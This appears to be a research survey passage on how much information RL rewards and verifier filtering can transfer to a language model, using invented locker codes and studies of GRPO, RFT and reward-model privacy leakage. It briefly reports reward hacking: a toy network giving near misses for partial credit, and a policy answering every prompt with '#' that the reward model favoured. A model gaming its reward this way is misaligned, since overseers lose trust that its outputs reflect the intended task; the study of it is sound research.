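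Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied what helps when a policy starts with no rewards. In their task, the prompt lists the connections in a star-shaped graph, and the policy has to give the path from the centre to a named endpoint. In the hard version, the centre has ten branches, each ten nodes long, and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never found the right path. Ordinary RL with groups of five failed, as the argument implies.

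Three methods designed for rare rewards failed too:

- VinePPO scores each step of the reasoning by finishing the solution several times from before and after that step. If every attempt to finish fails, every step scores zero, so it needs successes as much as ordinary RL does.
- Progress rewards score a step by how much it improves a second model's chance of finishing correctly. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two such models, which could solve about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. Both gave non-zero scores at least half the time, but the policy still solved nothing and often ended up repeating words. The researchers suspect that the second models worked too differently from the policy.
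- Best-of-N fine-tuning aims for at least one success among several attempts, which should encourage varied answers. When nearly every attempt fails, it pushes very hard against wrong answers, and the policy again fell into repetition.

All of these methods worked on a small graph with three branches of three nodes, which the model could solve about 20% of the time before training.

Prakash and Buvanesh mixed the hard graphs with an equal number of easier ones, which had five branches of five nodes. The policy then learned to solve the hard graphs, with no change to the RL algorithm. Other easy graphs didn't help, because the policy learned habits from them that don't work on the hard graphs. With two branches of five nodes, it learned to explore only two branches, and with five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly in the list of connections. A mixture of all the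 sizes did work, so the experimenter didn't need to know in advance which examples would help. Prakash and Buvanesh think the policy learned reusable skills from the five-by-five graphs, such as following a branch to its end and then going back.

Locker codes involve no such skills. The policy can carry over only the habit of answering with a two-digit number from one person to the next, which could raise the chance of a match from Tan and colleagues' 0.2% to at most 1%.

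Choosing the training questions more carefully has the same problem. Ellison and colleagues first gave a copy of the model a short trial run on 512 questions. They then concentrated the main run on questions from the whole pool that the model almost always got wrong before the trial and sometimes got right after it. This raised the share of useful groups on mathematics from 45.8% to 60.7%, because practice on some mathematics problems helps with others. Locker codes are unrelated to each other, so a trial could improve the model's odds only for the people included in the trial.

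### How many successes a run needs

One matching sample doesn't guarantee that the policy learns the code, because a single update may be too small to matter. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how many successes RL needs in small text puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a locked chest blocks the way out of a room, with a key and a hammer beside it. The key normally works four times out of five, but in a few games the lock has changed and only the hammer works. After two failures with the key, the hammer is the better choice.

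The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games, so they could control how often a model had seen a player switch tools after two failures. This ranged from once in 23 decisions to once in 23,000. They then ran GRPO with a reward for leaving the room in time. From each starting model, they calculated how many groups in the run should contain at least one attempt that switched tools and won. This is the formula for a single group, added up over every group in the run:

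expected successful groups = Σ [1 − (1 − qᵢ)^N]

Here qᵢ is the chance that one attempt at the problem in group i switches and wins, and N is the number of attempts in a group. A run with about 35 expected successful groups had an even chance of learning to switch. The chance was about one in ten with 10 such groups and about nine in ten with 80.

The number of successful groups matters more than the number of successful attempts, because a second success in the same group adds little. With the same total number of attempts, 9 of 10 runs learned to switch when each group had 4 attempts, but only 1 of 10 did when each group had 256. The same should apply to locker codes. If the policy makes 1,024 guesses at one code, groups of 8 give about ten groups with a match, and groups of 256 give fewer than four.

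These experiments also support the view that learning a rare answer mainly takes more samples. When players had switched in only one of 232 decisions, no run learned to switch with the standard budget, but 15 of 20 runs did with four or eight times that budget.

The results were nearly all or nothing. The researchers tested nine rules, each linking an obstacle to its usual tool. In 138 of the 210 runs, the policy learned to switch tools on none of the rules. It learned to switch on all nine in 53 runs, and on only some of them in the other 19. In one run the policy never tried the alternative tool on one of the rules, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, though they haven't examined the models' internal workings. All the rules follow the same pattern of trying the other tool when the usual one fails,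 so a success on any rule strengthens the same habit.

Locker codes have no common pattern, so a success on one person's code doesn't help the policy learn another's. Suppose a run asks about 100 people, 50 times each, sampling eight answers each time. About 390 of these groups of eight will contain a correct code, far more than the threshold of 35, but that is only about four groups per person. We should expect the policy to learn some people's codes and miss others, though it is unknown whether four successes are enough to learn a code. The threshold of 35 comes from particular puzzles and training settings, and even there a lower learning rate doubled or tripled it.

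Repeating problems is probably the best way to improve the odds. With the same number of groups, 6 of 10 runs succeeded when each problem appeared once, and all 10 succeeded when each appeared at least 32 times. An early success on a problem makes another success on that problem more likely, and for an arbitrary fact almost no other progress is possible.

Competition from other answers can instead make the correct answer less likely to be sampled. When switching was too rare to learn, RL cut its small starting probability by a quarter to a half, because the key kept earning rewards. Only 49 earns rewards on Ilse Marrant's question, but other people's codes earn rewards on theirs. If the policy learns 17 for Tomas Orvell, it may start to answer 17 for Marrant too, which would make 49 harder to find.

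### One lucky guess in RFT

RFT, like RL, requires the policy to sample the correct code by chance, but it can reuse that sample. In GRPO, a matching sample usually contributes to one update, after which the policy has to sample the code again. In RFT, the accepted sample becomes an ordinary SFT example, which the experimenter can repeat as often as necessary.

RFT therefore depends mainly on whether the policy guesses the code at least once. With 64 samples per question, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47%. Of 100 people's codes, about 47 would enter the training set, and the policy could learn them as well as if the experimenter had written the examples. To be 95% sure of finding all 100, the experimenter would need about 760 samples per question. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (2026) proves a general result of this kind for training on filtered samples. Apart from logarithmic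 factors, the number of samples per question is inversely proportional to the starting model's chance of answering correctly.

Running RFT in rounds gives each unsolved question 64 new guesses per round. Codes learned in the first round stay in the training set because the policy easily reproduces them. If the new guesses stayed evenly spread over the possible codes, two rounds would find 72% of the codes and five rounds 96%. However, a policy that has just trained on 47 codes may well repeat them when answering the remaining questions. The experimenter can avoid this by drawing the guesses for unsolved questions from the untrained model.

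On Abdulsalam and colleagues' symbol-rewriting puzzles, RFT improved faster than RL at first and then levelled off, while RL kept improving. RL's later gains came from combining several steps into valid shortcuts. That can't help with a locker code, so RFT might well keep its early lead there. Having the policy answer without reasoning first would help, because a lucky guess of 49 may otherwise come with an invented explanation, such as a rule about how the building numbers its lockers, and RFT would train the policy on that explanation too.

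### When the verifier accepts a wrong code

RFT trains on whatever the verifier accepts, and when right answers are rare, even a small error rate does a lot of damage. Suppose the verifier accepts right codes with probability a and wrong ones with probability f. The share of accepted codes that are right is

p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·f)

If p is 1% and the verifier accepts every right code, an f of 1% is enough to make half the accepted codes wrong. Sixty-four guesses contain on average 0.64 right codes and about 63 wrong ones, and the verifier accepts 1% of the wrong ones, or about 0.63. The best of Yue and Vance's judges without a reference answer had an f of 18% at the default threshold. At that rate, about 95% of the accepted locker codes would be wrong.

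If the verifier once wrongly accepts 17 for Ilse Marrant, 17 becomes a training example, and RFT can teach it to the policy as firmly as it would have taught the correct code, 49. Occasional random errors affect GRPO less, because one reward for 17 changes the policy only a little and the verifier will probably reject 17 the next time. If the verifier always accepts 17, both methods would train the policy toward the wrong code.

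Such errors can also hide successful learning. If the policy had learned the verifier's mistakes, an experimenter who scored it only against the true codes would wrongly conclude that it had learned nothing. Scoring it against the list of accepted answers as well would reveal what it had learned.

*HARDTESTGEN* (2025) reports a milder effect in programming. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on solutions that thorough tests had marked as wrong hurt its performance more than fine-tuning on solutions that had passed. Training on the passing solutions also lowered its success rate on a single attempt, but raised it within five and ten attempts. The effect of accepting wrong answers should be clearer with invented locker codes, because a wrong locker code contains nothing useful, while a faulty program may still have useful parts.

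### Hints that give the answer away

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used repeated rounds of an early form of RFT to improve the written reasoning of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They found that the model eventually stops solving new problems, because questions it always fails add nothing to the training set.

Their solution, *rationalisation*, is to put the correct answer in the prompt and ask the model for reasoning that leads to it. If the model succeeds, the program removes the hint and saves the question and the reasoning as if the model had managed without help. This is reasonable when the aim is better reasoning and the answers aren't secret. It also worked, and it improved accuracy especially quickly on arithmetic.

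If the fact is withheld, the hint reveals it to the policy. The prompt would state that Ilse Marrant's locker code is 49 and then ask for the code. The policy would copy the number, the verifier would accept it, and the program would delete the hint, leaving the question followed by "49", exactly as in SFT. The training set would then contain all 100 codes instead of 47 of them, along with all the eight-digit membership numbers.

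Some RL methods also supply the answer when every sample in a group fails. *EmoGavel* (2026), which trains a model to choose between two options, adds the correct choice to the group and gives it a positive advantage. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) adds SFT on correct solutions from a stronger model. Both are sensible ways to improve a model, but they show the policy the answer.

### Theory and experiments on filtered retraining

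Theoretical work gives some reason to expect that a verifier can pass on knowledge through filtering alone. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed a linear regression model, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs. The model generates data, and a verifier accepts or rejects each data point using its own estimate of the weights, which it never reveals. The program then refits the model to the accepted points and repeats the process. Yi and colleagues proved that, with suitably chosen inputs and more accepted data in each round, the model's weights converge to the verifier's estimate, even if that estimate is wrong.

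So yes/no verdicts can transfer numbers that only the verifier has, along with any errors in them. But linear regression is much easier to learn this way than a set of locker codes. The verifier accepts any data point that is close enough to its own prediction, so the accepted points move the model in the right direction even when none of them is exact. Every accepted point also provides evidence about the same few weights. With locker codes, the verifier rejects every wrong guess, however close, and an accepted code provides no evidence about anyone else's.

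*Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) reaches a similarly hopeful result for classification. Training on a model's own output worked as well as training on correct labels when a perfect verifier selected the output, and weaker verifiers generally did worse. But the theory covers only binary labels, so a model will often produce the right one by chance.

In one of Yi and colleagues' experiments, the verifier used reference summaries that the model didn't see during retraining. The researchers first fine-tuned SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, on an eighth of a collection of news summaries. The model then summarised the articles, and the verifier scored each attempt by its word overlap with the reference summary. The researchers retrained the model on the best-scoring eighth of the attempts. Over 15 rounds, scores on test articles rose and then levelled off, while retraining on unfiltered attempts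 brought no meaningful gain. The model was given the article each time, and the researchers tested it on other articles, so the gain reflects better summarising. It doesn't show whether the model had learned anything that appeared only in the reference summaries.

None of these experiments used invented facts that only the verifier held, and no published work appears to have tested RFT on such facts. A test would take little compute. Given an exact answer key, 64 evenly spread guesses per person and enough repetition in training, the policy should learn about 47 of 100 locker codes. The list of accepted guesses would show in advance which ones. If the policy then failed on those people, the problem would have to be in the fine-tuning, since the policy had already guessed their codes.

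## How much information a verdict carries

Information theory also helps explain why rewards could teach a locker code but not a membership number. It measures both facts and verdicts in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking out one of N equally likely values takes log₂ N bits, so Ilse Marrant's locker code takes log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, and her membership number takes 26.4 bits.

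An SFT example with the answer "49" supplies all 6.64 bits at once. A right-or-wrong verdict supplies at most one bit, and only when the policy had an even chance of being right. If a guess is right with probability p, the verdict carries on average

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, which is called its entropy. With p = 0.01, this comes to about 0.08 bits. A rejected guess rules out one code in a hundred and is worth only 0.0145 bits. A match is worth the full 6.64 bits, but it happens once in a hundred guesses and so adds about 0.066 bits to the average. Around four fifths of the information therefore comes from the rare matches.

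Dividing 6.64 bits by 0.08 bits per verdict gives an estimate of about 82 guesses to find the code. This lies between the earlier averages of 50 for a guesser who never repeats a wrong code and 100 for one who forgets every rejection. The guesser who never repeats needs fewer than 82 on average because each rejection makes the next verdict more informative. A verdict carries 0.47 bits when ten codes are left and a full bit when two are left. The forgetful guesser needs more than 82 because they learn only from the match, and GRPO resembles this guesser more closely.

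| Fact | Bits needed | Average bits from the first verdict | Average guesses without repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two-digit code | 6.64 | 0.081 | 50 |
| One of 128 names | 7 | 0.066 | 64 |
| Eight-digit number | 26.4 | 0.0000003 | 45 million |

Grading answers in groups doesn't help much. The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) works out how much a group's verdicts reveal when it contains M different answers out of N equally likely ones:

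log₂ N − ((N − M)/N) · log₂(N − M)

Eight different guesses at the locker code give 0.64 bits of information, about a tenth of what the policy needs. If some of the guesses are the same, they give less.

### One bit per episode

John Schulman and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab made the best-known version of this argument in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). LoRA freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. In their RL experiments, it worked as well as training the whole model, even at its smallest setting. They explain this by saying that RL gives the model very little to store.

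An episode is one sampled answer with its reward. The update from an episode is the advantage times the gradient of the answer's log-probability. That gradient depends only on the policy and the answer, so any information in the update about the verifier's knowledge must come through the advantage. If the advantage can take B different values, the update carries at most log₂ B bits of that information, however many weights it changes. SFT can get information from every token of the target.

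Schulman and Thinking Machines trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 answers to each. At one bit per answer, the run supplied at most 320,000 bits, while the smallest LoRA for an 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million weights. They claim this limit only for policy-gradient methods, such as GRPO. Other RL algorithms also learn to predict what they will observe, and might get much more information from each episode. They add that a policy that never earns a reward learns nothing, because its advantage never varies.

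One bit per guess is an upper limit, and verdicts on invented facts carry far less when the policy almost never guesses correctly. Suppose a run asks about 100 people 50 times each and samples eight answers each time, for a total of 40,000 guesses. At one bit per guess, the verdicts would supply 40,000 bits, more than enough for either the 100 locker codes, which need 664 bits, or the 100 membership numbers, which need 2,640. By the entropy formula, if the guesses are independent, the verdicts on locker codes carry about 3,200 bits, still nearly five times what is needed, but those on membership numbers carry only about 0.01 bits in total.

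*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), by Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares the ceiling with the length of the answers. When a model writes more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a verdict, it gets less than 0.0001 bits per token, and on tasks that take a million tokens, it gets less than a millionth of a bit per token. Ord estimates that next-word prediction supplies about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. RL's inefficiency is a serious problem for training on long tasks, but it hardly affects locker codes, because the policy can guess one in a few tokens.

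### What a rare success is worth

*sft v rl* quotes the AI researcher Rishabh Agarwal's objection that confirming a one-in-a-million solution should change the weights more than confirming a one-in-ten solution. He is right that confirming the rarer solution carries more information, about 20 bits compared with about 3.3.

This doesn't contradict the entropy calculation, which already counts a match on the locker code as the full 6.64 bits and then averages it with the 99 guesses in 100 that miss. Likewise, in RFT it takes about 100 guesses to get an accepted "49", which works out to about 0.066 bits per guess.

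Still, Agarwal's point implies that, even for arbitrary facts, the one-bit average doesn't cap what a policy can learn from a single rewarded answer. Tan and colleagues similarly argue that a rewarded sample contains the full answer, so the limit applies to answers that the policy doesn't produce.

One update may not store all of those 6.64 bits. GRPO gives a single match in a group of eight the same advantage whether the policy had a 1% chance of writing it or a one-in-a-million chance. The policy may therefore need several matches to learn a code that one match fully reveals.

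### When a few bits are enough

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for how RL can improve language models so much when rewards carry so little information. They agree that if the policy samples k answers to a question, the useful information is at most k times the entropy of the reward, and the rest of the text it writes is noise. But they describe the reward as a "sparser, cleaner signal" than a worked example. Features that lead to success correlate with high rewards, and other features don't. Over many samples, the effects of the useful features add up while the rest cancel out. A worked solution doesn't mark which of its features matter, so SFT trains the policy on all of them, including incidental wording.

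To test this, Morris and colleagues built a version of LoRA that can train as few as one number. They used it to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The model solved 76% of them at the start.

| Numbers trained | Accuracy after GRPO | Accuracy after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, so a very small change to the weights can have a large effect on behaviour. The researchers suggest that the model may already have had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. They tested only mathematics and caution that the result may not carry over to other fields.

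Twenty-six bytes, or 208 bits, may be enough to bring out a habit that helps with thousands of word problems, but that efficiency can't carry over to arbitrary facts. Each unrelated locker code takes another 6.64 bits, so 208 bits could hold at most 31 codes, whatever the training method.

SFT also avoids its usual disadvantage of training on irrelevant text when it is used to teach locker codes. Many words in a worked solution to a word problem have little to do with why it is correct, whereas the answer "49" contains only the fact. Ord likewise argues that some bits are more valuable than others. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board rarely is. This is a good reason to expect RL to do well on skills even though it receives few bits, but it doesn't make an unknown code any easier to find.

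### Scores for parts of an answer

The AI researcher Susan Zhang, also quoted in *sft v rl*, objected that the one-bit limit comes from giving a whole answer a single yes/no score, not from RL itself. If the verifier scores every token as right or wrong, the limit rises to one bit per token.

This objection applies to facts as well as skills, if the fact has parts. Suppose the verifier marks each digit of Ilse Marrant's code separately, so that 47 earns credit for the 4 but not for the 7. A guess then yields 0.94 bits on average instead of 0.08. A guesser who never repeats a rejected digit can search for both digits at once and needs about 7 guesses instead of 50. For the membership number, the average falls from 45 million guesses to about 9. Ten guesses are always enough, since each position has at most ten possible digits.

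Other kinds of feedback also make the search easier, as Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) show in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*. They analyse a learner that has to find a hidden sequence of L steps, with S options for each step. Their measure of difficulty is roughly the longest series of attempts in which the learner could not have worked out the next result from the earlier feedback. Treating the eight digits of a membership number as the steps gives these orders of magnitude:

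| Feedback on a wrong answer | Difficulty | Eight-digit number |
|---|---|---|
| Only that it is wrong | S^L | 100 million |
| The position of the first wrong digit | S × L | 80 |
| A correction of the first wrong digit | L | 8 |
| The whole number | 1 | 1 |

Most of the improvement comes from dividing the problem into parts, before the feedback contains any correct digits. The corrections in the last two rows contain correct digits, so a policy that read them would be learning the fact from text.

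Xu and colleagues' theory also assumes that the learner can work out which hypotheses the feedback rules out. In their experiments, a language model played Battleship and Minesweeper with the feedback in its prompt, and its weights never changed. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) applies the same theory to RL with written critiques and compares finding a long answer through yes/no rewards to looking for a needle in a haystack.

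Two methods transfer written feedback into the weights. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), the policy answers, reads a comment and answers again. Training then makes the improved answer more likely when the policy sees only the original question. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the model with the feedback in its prompt as a teacher, and trains the same model, without the feedback in its prompt, to match the teacher's prediction for each token. Both suit tasks like programming, where an error message can explain what went wrong, but any helpful comment about a locker code would leak information about the code itself.

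However, *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* also covers verifiers that return only a score. The program then uses the policy's own successful answers as feedback on its failed ones. This wouldn't leak Ilse Marrant's code, since the policy would have to guess 49 first. But the policy might learn more from a single match than it would with GRPO.

A teacher model can also score every token without writing any comments. In Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, the policy writes an answer and a stronger model grades each token by how likely it would have been to write that token. This denser signal seems to teach skills more efficiently. Thinking Machines cites results from Qwen3's developers, whose model reached 74.4% on a mathematics competition after 1,800 GPU hours of this training, compared with 67.6% after 17,920 GPU hours of RL.

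If the teacher knew the locker code and the model wrote numbers one digit at a time, the teacher's scores would work much like scoring each digit. But if 49 were a single token, the model would still have to guess it whole. Thinking Machines faced this problem when it wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents. The company notes that a model lacking the knowledge often starts with zero probability of producing the relevant tokens. It therefore trained the model on the documents first, then used the teacher's scores to restore the assistant's behaviour.

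A more detailed score doesn't guarantee more learning, either. Ord observes that a 32-bit reward could in theory carry 32 bits, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. Suppose, for example, that the verifier gave every answer about Ilse Marrant's locker a reward of 0.49. Anyone who read the score would know the code, but all eight answers in a GRPO group would get the same reward, so the policy would learn nothing. A score helps a policy-gradient method only if it differs between answers in a way that favours the right one.

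### A toy experiment

A blog post, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, reports a small independent test of these predictions. The test used a small neural network, not a language model. The network received the same input every time and had to memorise one random value between 1 and N. The author compared three kinds of training: showing the network the value, rewarding only an exact match, and giving a reward based on the distance from the value. The post gives a total of 60 runs but also mentions ten runs per condition, which would make 90, so the actual number is unclear.

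| N | Episodes when shown the value | Episodes with a right-or-wrong reward | Episodes with a distance reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 19 | 7,004 |
| 100 | 2 | 129 | No success in 10,000 |
| 500 | 2 | 599 | No success in 10,000 |

When the network was shown the value, it learned it in two episodes, however large N was. With right-or-wrong rewards, the number of episodes grew roughly in proportion to N^0.89. Random guessing with no memory of past misses would take N guesses on average, and the network took longer than that at all three sizes, 10, 100 and 500. This counts against the author's view that an exponent below 1 shows the network did slightly better than random search. More likely, the network needed some extra episodes to fix the value in its weights, and these made up a smaller share of the total as N grew.

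The results fit the entropy calculation much better than a flat rate of one bit per episode. At one bit each, seven episodes would be enough for N = 100. The network took 129, which is closer to the 100 needed by a guesser that forgets its past guesses. So a network can learn an arbitrary value from yes/no rewards alone, in about as many episodes as the theory predicts, when the value is easy enough to guess.

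The distance reward carried far more information but performed far worse. After one guess, an exact distance leaves at most two possible values, so a careful reasoner would need no more than three guesses. The author attributes the poor performance to reward hacking, in which the network learned to give near misses that earned partial credit. Scoring each digit should be less vulnerable to this. If the code were 49, an answer of 48 would earn half credit under digit scoring but could earn nearly full credit under a distance reward. But the experiment didn't test digit scoring, and a different distance formula or learning rate might have changed the outcome.

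The author also tried the task on a language model with about a billion parameters, using LoRA and N = 100. Only 3 of 120 runs succeeded, and none of the 3 used supervised training. Since the model failed to memorise one number even when trained directly on the answer, we can't use these runs to compare rewards with SFT. The author attributes the failure to the set-up, including a low learning rate and a limit of 500 episodes.

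## Experiments in which only the grader held the data

A small network can learn one arbitrary number from right-or-wrong rewards. Nobody appears to have shown the same for a language model, but three studies come close to testing it. One used random codes and an answer key, another used a trained reward model, and a third measured how strongly a reward model's preferences reappear in the policy.

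### Planted codes and an answer key

Tan and colleagues ran the closest test. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, through a LoRA adapter of rank 4. The adapter leaves each of the model's weight matrices W frozen and replaces it in use with

W + 2BA

where B has only four columns and A only four rows. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, B and A together contain 8,000 numbers instead of a million. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model. The whole adapter had 2.2 million trainable parameters.

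The rank-4 adapter had ample room for the secrets. In separate runs, Tan and colleagues had adapters memorise random tokens, and even rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5-0.5B stored more than 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, the rank-4 adapter could hold over 4 million bits, while the planted secrets total about 1,070 bits.

The researchers planted 18 two-digit codes among the training questions, each 4, 16 or 64 times, and 36 eight-digit identifiers, each 1, 4 or 16 times. Each method made three passes over the 2,000 questions. For a code planted four times, SFT therefore trained on the answer 12 times, while GRPO saw the question 12 times and made eight guesses each time. The researchers repeated every run with three random seeds.

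| Secret | Times planted | Bits stored by SFT | Bits stored by GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit code (6.6 bits) | 4 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Two-digit code | 16 or 64 | Almost all | 0 |
| Eight-digit identifier (26.4 bits) | 1 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Eight-digit identifier | 4 | 18.9 | 0 |
| Eight-digit identifier | 16 | 23.8 | 0 |

On average, SFT stored 92% of the bits in the two-digit codes and 60% of the bits in the eight-digit identifiers. The 60% is low mainly because it includes identifiers planted only once. With 16 plantings, SFT stored about 90%.

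The SFT figures for rarely planted secrets may depend on what else was in the training set. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on examples containing invented four-digit codes. They measured *exposure*, which is log₂ of the number of possible codes minus log₂ of the true code's rank when the codes are ordered by the likelihood the model assigns them. With 10,000 possible codes, the maximum is 13.29, reached when the true code ranks first. In GPT-OSS-20B, codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when every code appeared four times, but reached the maximum when other codes in the run were repeated more often. Tan and colleagues also mixed secrets planted different numbers of times, so SFT might have stored less of the rarer secrets if the training set had contained only those. It would probably still have stored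 the frequent ones, and GRPO failed on those too.

### What the matching samples did

GRPO never produced any of the eight-digit identifiers, as expected from the odds. The two-digit codes are more informative. For each code planted 64 times, GRPO sampled 1,536 answers, and between 0 and 10 of them matched. A policy guessing evenly among the hundred codes would have matched about 15 times. This model started with an average codelength of 9.1 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.18%, or about three expected matches.

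The matches had a small effect. For codes that the policy never guessed correctly, the codelength fell by an average of 0.10 bits, probably because rewards on other questions taught the model something about the format. The fall grew with the number of matches, up to 0.48 bits for the code that matched ten times. A fall of that size raises a probability by about 40%, for example from 0.18% to about 0.25%. The average codelength after GRPO was 8.9 bits, well above the 6.64 bits of a uniform guess, so the formula for stored bits gives zero. SFT brought the same codes down to 0.03 bits or less, so the model gave the right answer about 98% of the time.

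There was therefore some movement in the right direction despite the zero. After subtracting the 0.10 bits that unmatched codes also gained, the most successful code gained about 0.04 bits per match. At that rate, a code would need roughly 60 matches just to reach the level of a uniform guess. This is a crude extrapolation from a single code, and it ignores that matches become more frequent as a code becomes more likely.

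The trend also has another possible explanation. A number the model already favours will match the answer key more often, and training might make favoured numbers more likely for every user, whether or not they are right. Training a second group of models on a different answer key would separate the two effects, but Tan and colleagues used only one key.

The learning rate probably matters as well. SFT took codes planted four times from 9.1 bits to about 1.2 bits in 12 exposures, or around 0.65 bits per exposure. That is about 17 times GRPO's gain per match, but SFT's learning rate was ten times higher. Chaudhry, who also trained a LoRA adapter with GRPO, used a rate five times that of Tan and colleagues. The KL penalty is a less likely cause, because at Tan and colleagues' weight of 0.04 it would hardly restrain a rewarded answer.

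Tan and colleagues' experiment gives good evidence that GRPO with common settings doesn't store a code the policy almost never guesses. It gives much weaker evidence about a code the policy guesses often, because no code matched more than ten times, while Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' puzzles needed about 35 successful groups for an even chance of learning. Tan and colleagues note that GRPO could store more with longer training, another reward design or a task where the model often samples the stored content.

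### Rewards on answers the policy can already give

In one case from the same study, a model trained with GRPO did store information about particular training examples. The task was three-digit addition, which the untrained model got right 77% of the time. After training, accuracy on additions the model hadn't practised was 93.5–96% with SFT and 94% with GRPO.

To separate memorising from getting better at addition, Tan and colleagues counted how many bits each adapter saved in encoding the correct answers, compared with the untrained model. They did this for the 2,000 additions in the training set and for 2,000 others:

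G = bits saved on the training answers − bits saved on the other answers

General skill should save about the same number of bits on both sets, so a positive G suggests that the adapter has stored something about the examples it was trained on. But a difference in difficulty between the sets could also make G positive, so the researchers trained control adapters on a third set of additions and calculated G for them on the same two sets.

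| Method | G | G for the controls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 215 ± 19 | 22 ± 36 | About 193 bits |
| GRPO | 113 ± 4 | 55 ± 15 | About 57 bits |

SFT stored roughly three times as much as GRPO, though the spread among the controls makes that ratio imprecise. Both amounts are tiny. GRPO's 57 bits are about 0.03 bits per training example, while storing a single locker code takes 6.64 bits. The model could already work out most of the sums, so there was little to memorise.

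Still, the result is evidence that GRPO can store some example-specific information. In this task, the policy produced most of the right answers many times and was rewarded each time. With the same adapter and the same kind of reward, the policy stored nothing about the codes, which it rarely produced.

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplications. The model had to answer with one of the hundred strings from 00 to 99, so the researchers could calculate the probability of every possible answer. This removed the obstacle of sampling, because they could update the model on the exact expected reward instead of a handful of samples. A right answer with a probability of 1% therefore contributed to every update, as if the model had guessed an unlimited number of times.

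Before RL, Li and colleagues deliberately taught the model the answers to 64 questions unevenly, so that it answered some correctly about 90% of the time and others almost never. For seven of the questions, they showed it the right answer less than a tenth of the time. During RL, its average accuracy rose from 44% to 97% within 400 updates. At 97%, the errors add up to fewer than two questions, so the model must have learned most of those seven answers from rewards.

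The experiment doesn't test whether a model can learn facts that only the verifier has, because the products of single digits aren't arbitrary and the model had seen at least some of the right answers in earlier training. The model was also much smaller than any that people would use in practice. But the result suggests that a right-or-wrong reward can make a two-digit answer reliable once the answer gets enough weight in the updates.

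Li and colleagues found a complication that would affect locker codes. Their verifier also accepted one wrong answer to each question. When each question had its own accepted wrong answer, that answer fell from about 13% of rewarded answers to 2.5%. When all 64 questions accepted the same wrong answer, its share ended at 16% on average, though individual runs varied widely. The questions share the model's weights, so rejecting an answer on one question tends to lower its probability on the others. Ilse Marrant's code, 49, is wrong for almost everyone else, and each time the verifier rejects it for another person, it may become slightly less likely for her too. The effect needn't prevent learning, since most of the correct products were also wrong answers to nearly every other question.

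### A reward model trained on private code

In an earlier study, Pappu and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind put the data in a trained reward model instead of an answer key. They tested whether a code-completion assistant would reproduce users' private code if only the reward model had been trained on that code. The policy was Gemini Nano-1, with 1.8 billion parameters, and the reward model was T5-Base, with 220 million. The policy filled a gap in a program, and the reward model scored the result. RL did not otherwise use the program's original text for the gap.

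The private data consisted of 6,554 Python programs that Gemini Ultra had written around an invented software library. In 2,992 of them, the ones with the 100 invented file paths, the gap was a line that opened a file. In the other 3,562, all labeled "good", the gap was a randomly chosen line.

| Data | Reproduced after direct fine-tuning | Reproduced after RL against the reward model |
|---|---|---|
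| Randomly chosen lines | 17.6% | 0.9% |
| Invented file paths | 50% | 0% |

The first row counts near-copies of the original line that the control model didn't also produce. Pappu and colleagues conclude that putting sensitive data into a reward model carries a low risk of leaking it through the policy. They found similarly low rates with a larger reward model, with Gemini Pro as the policy, and with other datasets of code and ordinary text. This is useful evidence on the privacy question because the pipeline resembled one that a company might use.

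The evidence on whether rewards can teach a withheld fact is weaker. The check on the reward model covered only the file paths, and the model could pass it by scoring personal-looking paths highly in general. There was no such check for the randomly chosen lines. Because every one of those lines counted as good, training put little pressure on the model to learn exactly which line belonged in which program.

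One of the researchers' runs shows how coarse the information in the reward model could be. When they lowered the weight of the KL penalty to 0.005, the policy ended up answering every prompt with "#", which begins a comment in Python. Comments made up 40–50% of the lines in those programs, and the researchers suspect that the reward model had learned to associate comments with high scores. The policy had found an output that the reward model scored highly but that was far simpler than the private lines.

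They then trained another reward model on the file-path programs alone, so that comments no longer earned high scores, and kept the weak penalty. The policy still reproduced no private paths, even though the training settings list 177 passes over the prompts. This makes the KL penalty an unlikely explanation for the null result. (The paper's text and its table of settings disagree about the penalty weights used in some of the other runs.)

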